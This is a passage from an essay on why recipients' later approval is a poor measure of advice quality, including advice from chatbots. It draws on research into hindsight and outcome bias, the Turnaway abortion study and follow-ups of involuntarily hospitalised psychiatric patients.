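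For a poster, it is reasonable to count the extra contentment as a real benefit and to credit the advice that led to it. With moral advice, the recipient may become reconciled to a decision while the people it harmed do not. Keeping options open also has a value that a satisfaction rating may not reflect. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to reverse a decision is useful when its consequences are unclear, because people can choose again once they know more. If the bookkeeper talks to her friend first and learns that he is paying off a blackmailer, she can still go to the auditor, but she can't take back a report she has already made.

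Nobody in these studies made a serious moral decision, so the 10% is only an illustration. The true figure might be smaller, or even negative for some choices. The students who could not easily dismiss the clinicians' verdict stayed unhappy with it, and someone whose report led to a friend's suicide may find no comforting way to see what happened. Final advice probably gains most when the recipient has a comforting way to see the outcome, which a chatbot can supply.

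Evaluators could look for the effect by asking people what they think of the advice shortly before and after they lose the ability to reverse their decision. If approval rises when nothing else has changed, the rise is not evidence that the advice was good. Evaluators could also compare advisers only on choices that are about equally hard to reverse, though this would leave out cases where the main disagreement is whether to do something irreversible.

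### Feeling fine and having chosen rightly

Even an accurate report of someone's feelings can fail to show whether a decision was right. If academics who were denied tenure are nearly as happy five years later as those who received it, their happiness doesn't show whether the university judged their work fairly. They could be just as happy if the committee had refused them all out of prejudice.

Levine and colleagues cite a study that found people's day-to-day emotions were much the same a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as before them, and observe that this doesn't make precautions against another attack unjustified. Similarly, the bookkeeper's general happiness might be the same a year later whether she reported the fraud or hid it. An evaluator who measured only her happiness would conclude that her choice hadn't mattered, even though it determined whether the owners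 recovered half their money or lost more of it.

The evaluator would learn more by asking how she feels about the choice itself, but still wouldn't know whether she endorses it. If she had kept quiet, she might feel only relief and still admit, when asked directly, that keeping quiet was wrong.

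## Judging a decision after its result is known

Asking the bookkeeper whether she chose rightly avoids measuring her mood, but she still answers knowing how things turned out. Psychologists have studied two ways this knowledge can distort a judgement. Hindsight bias makes a result look more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by its result when the decider could not have known that result. If the office turns against the bookkeeper, she may show hindsight bias by deciding that the adviser should have seen it coming. She may instead show outcome bias by accepting that nobody could have seen it coming and still thinking worse of the advice.

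### How results come to look foreseeable

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a last sentence that presented one of four possible results as true, so most of them read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the passage.

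Students who read no result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and in every one, learning of a result raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading a result also affected which facts students considered relevant. On a seven-point scale, they rated the relevance of British officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses" at 4.28 if they had read no result and 5.78 if they had read that the British had won.

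Telling people to ignore the result hardly helped. When Fischhoff instructed another 80 students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average rise was still 9.2 points. In another study, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, then tried to recall their estimates up to six months later. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The bookkeeper could make the same mistake when recalling what she thought on the day she asked for advice.

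Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of such attempts, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. However, the same bias appears clearly in the larger studies of moral judgement described below.

### Blaming a surgeon for bad luck

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether a decision's result affects how people judge it even when they know the true odds, which hindsight bias alone would not explain. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once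 where the operation succeeded and once where the man died. They also rated versions in which the patient himself decided.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online as part of psychologist Gilad Feldman's replication programme. Each participant saw only one version. Students in the original study saw more than one, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller.

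| Average rating (−3 to 3) | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician decided, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient decided, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician decided, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient decided, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In both studies, failure lowered people's opinion of the physician more than their opinion of the patient. People may judge someone who chose for another person more harshly than someone who chose for himself. If so, bad luck would lower an adviser's score more than it lowers recipients' opinion of their own choices.

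The two groups of participants disagreed about whether results should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said that results should not count, though their ratings still showed the bias. Online, only 44 of 705 people said so, and those 44 also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The other online participants' ratings can hardly be called inconsistent with their stated views, but they gave those views just after rating a decision whose result they knew, and some may have been defending that rating.

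Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to grading an adviser. The patient can't decide and asks the physician's advice, and the physician knows the patient will take it. Other hospital staff carry out the procedure, so a death is not evidence of the physician's surgical skill. The researchers analysed only ratings from people who said that results should not affect their ratings. After a good result, these people still rated the decision slightly higher, by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30, and predicted that the physician would be slightly more competent in future, by 3.4 points out of 100.

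The bias can also lead people back to the worse adviser. Baron and Hershey described a classmate who chooses which deck to draw from for both players, who each get $20 if the card is red. One deck is half red, and the other has an unknown mix. The classmate tries the unknown deck first and then switches. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few reds, but not after a red one. Yet when both cards were red, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When both cards were black, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

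None of the participants in these experiments judged their own choices. The bookkeeper has followed the advice and may want to defend it, or may have found a comforting way to see the result. This could partly offset the bias after a bad result and add to it after a good one.

### The same bias in moral verdicts

Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer, in *Moral Hindsight*, found a similar effect when people judged whether an action was morally permissible. They analyzed responses from 671 people in the United States, who each read one of six dilemmas. In one, a government could prevent famine by growing a genetically modified corn that might cause allergies and damage food chains. Others concerned a new flu vaccine and a threat to torture a kidnapper. A third of the participants didn't know whether the harmful side effect would occur, a third learned that it had, and a third learned that it hadn't.

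| What participants knew | Judged the action impermissible | Average estimated chance of the side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Result unknown | 31% | 46% |
| Side effect occurred | 43% | 61% |
| Side effect did not occur | 19% | 29% |

Approval of the same action ranged from 57% to 81% depending on how it turned out. The researchers had told people who knew the result to estimate how likely it was as if they didn't know it.

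The 274 participants who gave a trade-off between costs and benefits as their main reason judged the action more harshly after a bad result. The other 397 gave reasons such as the size of the threat or the wrongness of the act itself, and their verdicts didn't shift detectably. Both groups overestimated how foreseeable the result was. The bookkeeper who reported her friend may therefore be more likely to still endorse her decision after a bad year at work if she thinks she owed the owners the truth than if she expected reporting to do more good than harm. Two advisers who recommend the same thing for different reasons could then get different hindsight scores. However, the participants chose their reasons after giving their verdicts, so the study doesn't show that the reasons caused the difference in verdicts.

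### Ways of asking that reduce the effect

Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, tried several ways of making people's judgements depend less on the result. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she expects no flood and spends the flood-barrier money on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. The river stays low in one ending, while in the other a sudden downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. People who read the fatal ending judged a flood more likely and the farmer more negligent, and they assigned her more blame and punishment.

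The table shows the difference in blame and punishment between the two endings, in standard deviations. The last two rows come from a separate group of participants.

| How people judged the farmer | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| After reading one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| After estimating the flood risk, then reading one ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Comparing a lucky and an unlucky farmer side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |
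| After reading one ending (second group) | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| After reading both possible endings and learning which happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Estimating the risk beforehand made little difference, and the small reduction could be due to chance. Showing people both endings worked better. It shrank the gap in punishment by almost two-thirds, and the ending no longer detectably affected how likely people thought the flood had been or how negligent they thought the farmer was. The drop in blame was also large but fell just short of statistical significance. According to Kneer and Skoczen, the best method was to have an expert state the probability of the harm.

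When people compared the two farmers directly, more than 60% blamed them equally. Most people apparently don't think luck should affect blame once they can see that luck is the only difference. About half still gave the unlucky farmer a different punishment, which suggests that many people think the result matters for punishment.

An evaluator could adapt the two-endings method for the bookkeeper by describing, before asking about the advice, one way that reporting the fraud might have gone well and one way it might have gone badly. Supplying an expert's probability would be harder. Hydrologists can estimate the risk of a flood, but nobody has good figures on how often colleagues turn against someone who reports fraud.

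### Regretting the result or the decision

Regret is an obvious thing to ask about, but the word covers two complaints. The psychologists Terry Connolly and Marcel Zeelenberg distinguish regret that a result is worse than the alternative from self-blame for having decided badly. The two often go together, but not always. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has good reason to blame himself for the decision, even though he has nothing to regret about the result. Someone whose careful choice ends badly may regret the result without having reason to blame himself.

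The wording of a follow-up question can select one or the other. Suppose four bookkeepers each receive advice about a fraud and judge it without any bias:

| Advice and result | "Do you wish it had turned out differently?" | "Given what you could have known then, was it a mistake to follow the advice?" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice, good result | No | No |
| Sound advice, bad result | Yes | No |
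| Careless advice, good result | No | Yes |
| Careless advice, bad result | Yes | Yes |

An evaluator who asks recipients only whether they wish things had turned out differently would rank a careless adviser who got lucky above a sound one who didn't. "Do you regret following the advice?" is worse in a way, because each recipient can decide for herself whether it refers to the advice or the outcome. "Knowing what you know now, would you follow it again?" invites her to use the outcome in her answer.

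Better wording won't entirely remove the result's influence. Baron and Hershey's students knew they were rating "the quality of thinking that went into" each decision, and the result still affected their ratings. Even the result of an option nobody had chosen affected them. In one case, a man takes a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 15.1 on average when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. The bookkeeper never finds out what silence would have led to, so she has to imagine it, and her verdict may depend on what she imagines.

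Regret also seems to change with time. Aiyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people regretted failed actions more than failures to act. In the 1990s, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued that this holds mainly in the short term, and that people looking back over many years tend to regret what they didn't do. Later studies have given mixed results. When Feldman's group repeated several of the original studies, most showed the pattern, but more weakly. If the pattern holds for moral choices, advice to report a fraud would look worse after a month than after twenty years, and the reverse would be true of advice to keep quiet. Evaluators who survey everyone once, after the same delay, would unknowingly favour one kind of advice.

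### Judging advice by what was knowable

A rival standard is to judge advice by what the adviser could have known when giving it, regardless of the result. Baron and Hershey defend this standard for decisions in general. They quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision is "a bet" and should be judged by its stakes and odds. By this standard, the adviser in the earlier example of the corrupt auditor would not be at fault if the auditor's record had been spotless.

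"Knowable" has to include what the adviser could have found out by asking. An adviser that never asked whether the auditor was a friend of the colleague can't be excused for not knowing. Failing to ask is just as serious when the auditor turns out to be honest, but an evaluator who investigates only the cases that went wrong will miss it there.

Results still have a proper use when the evaluator doesn't know what the adviser knew. Suppose half of advisers are careful and half are careless, and that careful advisers' advice goes wrong 10% of the time and careless advisers' advice 40%. One bad result raises the chance that an adviser was careless from 50% to 80%, so the evaluator is right to be suspicious. But if she can read the whole conversation and knows the odds at the time, she can judge the adviser's care directly and learns nothing more about it from the result. Results can also improve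 future advice by showing that the estimated odds were wrong, although it takes a run of similar cases to show this reliably.

Judging a decision by what was knowable at the time removes the effect of luck, but it again leaves no agreed correct answer to score the advice against. Two ethicists who agree about every probability may still disagree about what the bookkeeper owed her friend. Some philosophers, notably Bernard Williams in his work on moral luck, also argue that results can affect whether a choice was justified, a view discussed in a later section.

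### Does luck average out?

A defender of hindsight scores could accept all this for a single case but reply that luck cancels out over many recipients. Even if one bookkeeper may have been unlucky in her auditor, a thousand bookkeepers wouldn't all be unlucky. If one adviser's recipients still endorse its advice more often than another's, luck is unlikely to be the reason.

Two invented advisers show the problem with this reply. Adviser A tells people to confront a suspected thief alone, which usually gets the money back quickly but occasionally ends in serious violence. Adviser B tells them to go to an auditor, which works slightly less often but never goes very badly. The numbers measure how much better or worse off each recipient ends up.

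| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | +1 for 90% of people | +1 for 80% of people |
| Bad result | −20 for 10% of people | −0.5 for 20% of people |
| Average result | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Hindsight score if people endorse whatever turned out well | 90% | 80% |

A's advice does harm on average and B's does good, but A usually gets the higher score. Surveying more people makes this wrong ranking more likely because, as with the biased raters in simulated hindsight, a larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias. A scores higher about four times in five with 25 recipients each, about 97% of the time with 100 each, and almost always with 1,000 each.

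This happens because the score counts how many people did well but not how much the others lost. A is worse than B on average if its bad result is a loss of more than 2 points (0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7). But A's score is 90% whether the other 10% lose 2 points or 2,000.

The example exaggerates the bias, because real people don't base their endorsement entirely on the result. Suppose instead that they approve at the rates in *Moral Hindsight*, 81% after a good result and 57% after a bad one. A would then score 78.6% and B 76.2%, so A would still lead, but by much less. If 57% of the people who suffered a small loss still endorsed B's advice, B would overtake A only if fewer than about a third of those who suffered a disaster still endorsed A's. That may well happen after serious violence, but an evaluator can't assume it, because people often come to terms with bad results.

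The averages can also mislead if the sample is too small to include rare disasters. Suppose A's disaster strikes one person in 1,000, who loses 2,100 points, while everyone else gains 1. The average result is still about −1.1. But a survey of 500 recipients would have a 61% chance (0.999^500) of including no disaster, and A would then score 100%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 recipients for a 95% chance of including at least one. The survey would have to be larger still if people who suffer the disaster are less likely to reply, and those who die in a confrontation can't reply at all.

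### What graded ratings would repair

The defender's reply works much better if recipients rate how good or bad the result was, instead of only saying whether they endorse the advice. The average rating would approach −1.1 for A and +0.7 for B, so luck would cancel out and the better adviser would score higher. About 100 recipients per adviser would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

An ordinary rating scale doesn't have that range. If it runs from −1 to +1, A's victims can answer only −1, and A still wins by 0.8 to 0.7. B wins only if the scale goes below −2. On a scale from −3 to +3, B wins by 0.7 to 0.6, but evaluators would need about 1,400 recipients per adviser to detect that difference reliably. A seven-point satisfaction scale could easily be too narrow, since people may give the lowest mark to an unpleasant month at work and have nothing lower for a ruined life. Evaluators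 could add separate questions about specific disasters, such as losing a home or being assaulted, and decide in advance how heavily to weigh them.

The question must also be about the size of the gain or loss. "How right was the advice, from 1 to 7?" also has a graded scale, but someone who confronted a thief and got the money back could sincerely answer 7, and so could 90% of A's recipients. If the remaining 10% all answered 1, A would average 6.4 even though its advice does more harm than good.

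Even with graded ratings, the sample can miss rare disasters, and two people can give the same number to very different losses. Recipients also can't report how the advice harmed other people. An evaluator might therefore show the original conversation to judges who don't know what happened and ask them to list the worst plausible results of the advice. The judges would disagree about some moral questions, but they could notice that A was sending people to confront thieves alone without knowing whether anyone was hurt.

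## Women who obtained or were denied an abortion, asked over five years

Researchers can't randomly assign who has a child, so the Turnaway Study made use of clinics' limits on how late in pregnancy they would perform an abortion, which sometimes lead to different outcomes for very similar people. The study followed women in the United States who had sought an abortion. Some reached a clinic shortly before its limit and had the abortion, while others arrived shortly after it and the clinic turned them away. Over the next five years, interviewers asked both groups how they felt about what had happened.

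### Either side of a clinic's limit

The demographer Diana Greene Foster led the study at Advancing New Standards in Reproductive Health (ANSIRH), a research group at the University of California, San Francisco. In *The Evidence That Abortion Improves Lives*, a 2022 Current Affairs interview, she said that an ideal study would randomly assign people to have an abortion or a baby without their knowing which had happened. Such a study is impossible, and it couldn't measure hindsight endorsement anyway, because people can't judge a path they don't know they took. The practical alternative was to use clinics' gestational limits, which ranged from ten weeks to the end of the second trimester, depending on state law and clinic and doctor policies.

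Between 2008 and 2010, the researchers recruited 956 women at 30 facilities in 21 states. Of these women, 452 had an abortion in the two weeks before their clinic's gestational limit, 231 were turned away because they were up to three weeks past it, and 273 had first-trimester abortions (Biggs, Brown and Foster, 2020, *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years*). Interviewers telephoned each woman about eight days after her clinic visit and then every six months, for up to eleven interviews, and sent her a $50 gift card after each one.

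The groups seem to have started out in similar positions. According to ANSIRH's *Introduction to the Turnaway Study* (2022), their credit reports were alike for the three years before the pregnancy and diverged afterwards. But some women found another clinic after the first one refused. At one site all but one of the women turned away did, and the researchers left that site out of their analyses. The women most determined to have an abortion may have been the most likely to keep looking, so those who gave birth may have been readier than the rest to accept having a baby.

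### Women who had the abortion

*Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Kimport and colleagues, 2015) covers the first three years of answers from 667 women who had abortions. At every interview, the women answered yes, no or don't know to whether, given the situation, the decision to have an abortion was right for them. The researchers counted "don't know" as no. About 95% said yes each time. *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca, Samari and colleagues, 2020) found that about 95% still said yes at five years.

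News reports often give 99% instead, which comes from statistical models that adjust for women's circumstances and for dropout. In the 2015 paper, it is the probability that a typical participant would say yes, which can be higher than the share who do. Suppose 95 out of 100 women each have a 99.5% chance of saying yes, and the other five each have a 10% chance. The typical woman's chance is 99.5%, but only about 95 women will say yes. In the 2020 paper, the modelled figure rose from 97.5% at one week to 99.0% at five years, a difference that could be due to chance. The unadjusted 95% is closer to a hindsight score.

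Many women who thought they had made the right decision also had painful feelings about it. One week after an abortion near the limit, 41% felt some regret and 90% felt some relief, according to the Guttmacher Institute's *One Week Later, Women Denied an Abortion Feel More Regret*. About 95% called the decision right, but an evaluator who treated any regret as disapproval would have concluded that 41% rejected it. Both feelings had faded by five years, when relief averaged 1.0 and regret 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. By then, the researchers classed 6% of women as having mainly negative emotions.

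Community disapproval also seems to have mattered. At five years, the modelled share who called the decision right was 99.5% among women who thought nobody in their community would look down on them for it, and 97.7% among those who expected strong disapproval. There was no clear difference at one week, but one appeared two to three years later, perhaps because disapproval wore some women down, or because women who came to doubt the decision began to notice more disapproval.

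"Right for them" is also a narrower claim than "morally right". ANSIRH reports that more than a third of women in the study believed abortion was morally wrong or could be wrong in some circumstances. Some of these women probably still answered that their own abortion had been the right decision for them.

### Women denied the abortion

Because the women in the other group hadn't had an abortion, Rocca and colleagues asked them whether they still wished they could have had one, instead of whether having it had been right for them. Snyder (2024), director of the anti-abortion organization Secular Pro-Life, quotes the results from a 2021 paper by Rocca and colleagues. One week after the clinic refused, 59% said yes and 6% didn't know. At the first interview after the birth, 11% said yes and 1% didn't know. The two answers combined made up 7% around the child's first birthday and 4% at five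 years.

| | Women who had an abortion | Women denied one |
|---|---|---|
| What interviewers asked | Whether, given the situation, the decision to have an abortion was right for them | Whether they still wished they could have had the abortion |
| How researchers counted "don't know" | With "no" | With "yes" |
| One week | About 95% said it was right | 65% still wished for it or didn't know |
| Five years | About 95% said it was right | 4% still wished for it or didn't know |

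The second analysis began with 161 women, so 4% is about six people at most. The 2021 paper attributes part of the change to bonding with the child and to other good events in the women's lives. Snyder (2021), in *Five years later, 96% of women denied abortion no longer wish they...*, reports from Foster's book on the study that at five years, 15% of the women who had placed the baby for adoption still wished they could have had the abortion, compared with 2% of those raising the child. The 15% is probably only a few women, but it fits the idea that attachment changed the answers. A later section discusses whether a parent's attachment to a child can show that having the child was the right choice.

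The 95% and 96% figures are not equivalent, because the first group judged a decision they had made, while the second reported whether they still wished they had had the abortion a clinic denied them. A mother may stop wishing she had had the abortion because her daughter would not exist, and still think that she was right to seek one and that the clinic should have provided it.

People on both sides of the abortion debate have reworded the second result. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, says that 96% were "glad they had kept their pregnancies", which is much more positive than no longer wishing for an abortion. According to The Christian Institute's *Only 5% of women regret being denied an abortion*, Foster said that about 5% still wished they hadn't had the baby and that the rest "adjust". Some women could agree with one of these statements and reject the others.

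### The women who did not answer

Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to take part, and 85% of those completed the first interview, so the study began with about 32% of eligible women. Of those who had had an abortion, 72% gave an interview in the last two years of the study.

Critics suspect that the Turnaway sample is missing women who were unhappy with their abortions. One critic, the researcher David Reardon, has long argued that abortion harms women. In *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction*, he and his colleagues describe the sample as unrepresentative and suggest that negative feelings may surface only after decades. They surveyed 1,000 US women aged 41 to 45 through a commercial online panel.

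Rocca and colleagues reply that 38% participation is within the usual range for large studies of this kind, especially when the subject carries a stigma. They also see no reason why women's decisions to join would depend on how their feelings later changed. The second point supports the finding that approval did not decline, but it defends the 95% figure less well, because a woman with serious doubts on the day could have refused to take part. The researchers gave a better answer by repeating the 2015 analysis using only clinics where more than half of eligible women joined, and the results were largely the same.

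Dropout is a separate problem. Rocca and colleagues found that women who left within three years had felt less relief and happiness at the first interview than those who stayed (an average of 3.0 out of 8, compared with 3.8), though they had been no less likely to call the decision right. By the end of the study, the researchers found no difference in early emotions between women who had stayed and women who had left. But a woman's answer at one week can't show whether she later changed her mind and left the study for that reason.

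If women who had abortions joined the study at the same rate as everyone else, about 23% of those eligible were still answering in the last two years (0.32 × 0.72). Of these, 95% endorsed the decision, so known endorsements cover about 22% of eligible women. The true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 99%, depending on how the missing women would have answered. For it to be below half, fewer than 37% of the missing women would have to endorse the decision, compared with 95% of those who replied. The 95% could well be too high, but the missing women would have to differ extraordinarily from those who replied for a majority to have thought the abortion was wrong for them.

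The same doubts apply to women denied an abortion, since those who coped badly may have been harder to keep in touch with. Reardon's survey could pick up feelings that take longer than five years to emerge, but it has its own selection problem, because panel members volunteer for surveys in return for small rewards. Women in their forties may also be recalling a decision made twenty years earlier. The survey also can't show how women who had an abortion would have felt without it.

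### High approval on both paths

Suppose one adviser had told women in this position to have an abortion and another had told them to continue the pregnancy. If their clients answered as these women did, about 95% of the first adviser's clients would call the decision right five years later, and 96% of the second's would not wish they had had an abortion. Both advisers would score very well, but the scores would not show whose clients had done better.

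Levitt's coin tossers also showed similar approval after opposite advice, but they were all free to ignore the coin, whereas the women whom clinics turned away had tried to get an abortion. If people can come to accept even an outcome they tried to avoid, an adviser's high score need not mean that the advice suited them. Snyder, whose sympathies lie with continuing the pregnancy, similarly concludes in her 2021 article that most people come to accept whichever outcome they had.

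The women may have accepted their outcome partly because they got used to something they couldn't reverse, but having an abortion and being denied one may also have both turned out tolerably well for most of them. If so, their answers were accurate and not self-deception, but an evaluator still couldn't use them to choose between the two paths.

The answers at one week come closer to a comparison. Nearly all the women who had had an abortion thought it was right, and most of those denied one still wished they had had it. The women denied an abortion were favouring a path they had not taken, so acceptance of what happened can't explain why the two groups agreed. But they gave these answers before giving birth, when they could only imagine what raising the child would be like. By five years, as the women gained the experience that makes hindsight useful, the two groups no longer favoured the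 same path.

Snyder also objects to the words researchers use for the two groups. They write of "decision rightness" among women who had abortions, but Snyder quotes a letter to the New York Times in which Foster wrote that most women denied one "eventually reconcile themselves to parenting". Some difference in wording is reasonable, since only the first group got to act on its decision. But an evaluator who calls approval "endorsement" after one outcome and "coping" after the other has partly decided the comparison before looking at any answers.

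### What could tell the paths apart

Asking both groups the same question would help. Every woman in the study had sought an abortion, so interviewers could have asked all of them whether seeking it had been right, or which path they would now choose. If 90% of one group and 70% of the other chose the same path, that would be much better evidence for it than approval from only the women who had taken it. If each group chose the path it had taken, the evaluator would at least know that the women's answers depended on what had happened to them.

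Even if both groups were asked the same question, they might answer differently because receiving or being denied an abortion had changed the standards they judged by. In *Attitudes toward abortion after receiving vs. being denied an abortion*, Woodruff, Gould and colleagues (2018) followed the views of 812 participants. Years later, women denied an abortion were less likely to support the legal right to one than women who had received one.

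The study did use some of the same measures for both groups. Biggs, Upadhyay and colleagues (2014) found in *Does abortion reduce self-esteem and life satisfaction?* that women denied an abortion initially had lower self-esteem and life satisfaction than women who obtained one. ANSIRH reports that the groups' mental health was similar within six months to a year, so these measures didn't distinguish the groups for long either.

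The two groups differed more in health and money. Over five years, women who gave birth after being denied an abortion reported more chronic pain and worse overall health than women who obtained one. They also had almost four times the odds of a household income below the federal poverty level, and had more debt and lower credit scores for years. Snyder points out that many of the financial differences shrank or disappeared, with incomes and employment similar by the end and measures of financial distress converging after about three years. This counts against any claim of permanent poverty, but several years of hardship are still a harm. Two women died of pregnancy-related causes after being denied an abortion and giving birth, and their deaths could not lower the approval rate because only survivors could answer.

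Even a complete comparison of health, money and approval would not settle whether abortion is morally permissible. Of the women who had abortions, 95% thought they had decided rightly, and 96% of those denied an abortion no longer wished for it. Neither figure gives anyone a reason to stop believing that a fetus has a right to life, or that a woman is entitled to decide whether to continue a pregnancy.

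But the answers can test factual claims made in arguments and advice about abortion. In 2007, when the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on a method of later abortion, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that some women come to regret the choice, while admitting that the Court had found "no reliable data" on how many. A small minority of the women who took part in the study concluded that they had chosen wrongly. This evidence counts against an adviser's prediction that a woman will probably come to think her abortion was a mistake. It also counts against the prediction that a woman who can't get an abortion will probably still wish five years later that she had had one.

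## Patients asked to approve treatment they had refused

Psychiatric hospitals sometimes treat people who have refused treatment, unlike the clinics in the Turnaway Study, which denied women an abortion they wanted. Many psychiatrists expect some of these patients to be glad of the treatment later, and researchers have followed up with patients to ask whether they are.

### The "thank you" theory

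In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone coined the term "thank you" theory for the idea that doctors may override a patient's refusal if the patient would later be thankful. According to *Parens Patriae Considerations in the Commitment Process*, the theory assumes that an ill person who is temporarily unable to make life-sustaining choices will be grateful, on recovery, that a clinician stepped in.

Stone's own test was whether a reasonable person with the same illness would give up some freedom, in that particular institution, for treatment that had produced certain results in similar cases. He also required that the illness be serious and reliably diagnosed, and that the patient had refused treatment without being competent to do so. A doctor can apply this test on the day of admission, without waiting to see whether the patient is later grateful, but needs to know how earlier patients fared.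 If most of them still resented their treatment once they were well, it would be hard to maintain that a reasonable person would give up freedom for it.

### What patients said afterwards

*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner and colleagues, 1999) points out a flaw in one early attempt to check this. In 1983 a research team interviewed 75 detained patients, then re-interviewed 35 who had strongly objected to their detention before they were discharged. Their answers had become more favourable. But people chosen for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time even if their views haven't changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

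Gardner and colleagues followed patients whether or not they thought at admission that they needed to be in hospital. They interviewed 433 people, 140 of them involuntary patients, within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interviewed 270 of them again about a month after discharge. Of the 64 who had first said that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed it. Of the 198 who had first said they needed it, only 9 (5%) changed their minds.

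The 52% overstates how often detained patients changed their minds, because about two in five of the people who had denied needing hospital were admitted voluntarily. Among those admitted involuntarily, the figure was 39%. Patients hardly changed their answers about how much others had pressured them, how fairly staff had treated them or how they felt about being admitted. The researchers found little sign that coerced patients were grateful, even among those who now thought they had needed hospital.

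Researchers in a larger study in England asked patients more directly about the detention itself. They identified 1,570 people detained at 22 hospitals, interviewed 778 of them soon after admission and reached 396 a year later. Each person rated the detention from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"), and 40% gave a rating above 5. Only a quarter of the original group answered, so the figure for the whole group could be anywhere from about 10% to 85%.

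At the Maudsley Hospital in London, another team interviewed 200 newly admitted patients to assess their *capacity*, the medical and legal term for the ability to decide about treatment for oneself. It involves understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about it and expressing a choice. The team judged that 115 patients lacked capacity. They saw 94 of these patients again at discharge or after a month, whichever came first, and asked whether "the right decisions" had been taken on their behalf. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) said yes, as did 20 (41%) of the 49 who had not regained it but could answer.

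### Why the rates differ so widely

*Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which the share of patients who later thought their involuntary admission was justified or their treatment beneficial ranged from 33% to 81%. Later studies have not narrowed this range much. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers ten European countries and reports 63% approval at three months. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* gives two very different figures for the same group of South African patients.

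| Patients | When asked | What they were asked about | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania and Virginia, had denied needing hospital | About a month after discharge | Whether they had needed hospital | 52% |
| The same, involuntary patients only | About a month after discharge | Whether they had needed hospital | 39% |
| London, regained capacity | At discharge or one month | Whether the right decisions were taken | 83% |
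| London, had not regained capacity | At discharge or one month | Whether the right decisions were taken | 41% |
| England, detained patients | One year after admission | Whether detention was right | 40% |
| Ten European countries, involuntary patients | Three months | Whether they approved of admission | 63% |
| South Africa, involuntary patients | At discharge | Whether they had needed admission | About two-thirds |
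| South Africa, involuntary patients | At discharge | Whether they were pleased about it | Over a third |

The South African figures show that patients' approval depends heavily on what they are asked. A patient can believe that she was dangerously ill and needed to be in hospital, yet be unhappy about how she was admitted. In England, Christina Katsakou and colleagues found a middle group who thought that hospital had prevented further harm but that a shorter, voluntary stay or help at home might have been enough. A yes-or-no question classes these patients as either approving or disapproving.

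Patients who recover are also more likely to approve. The London team's 83% comes only from people who had recovered enough to decide for themselves, and most of the others had not recovered within a month. Among everyone who answered, 49 of 84 approved, or 58%. The patients who remained unwell had some reason to doubt the decisions, since the treatment had not yet restored their capacity. Similarly, *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that many young people are grateful for compulsory treatment once they are recovering, particularly if they have good relationships with their families and clinicians. These accounts don't include patients who died or dropped out of care.

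Patients may also say they approve because they want to leave hospital. Some of the London patients were still on the ward when the researchers questioned them, and the team acknowledged that they may have hoped the right answer would shorten their stay. The researchers stressed that they were independent of the clinical staff, but patients couldn't be sure of that. Gardner and colleagues reduced this problem by waiting until patients were back in the community and under no legal compulsion to have treatment. In the ten-country study, 152 of the 1,353 patients were still in hospital at three months. Even if all 152 approved, so did 695 of the other 1,201, or 58%. Pressure on inpatients therefore can't explain most of the approval in that study. But patients can still depend on hospital staff after they leave. In the English study, hospitals detained 15% of the patients again within a year,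 and some patients may have been wary of criticizing people who could detain them again.

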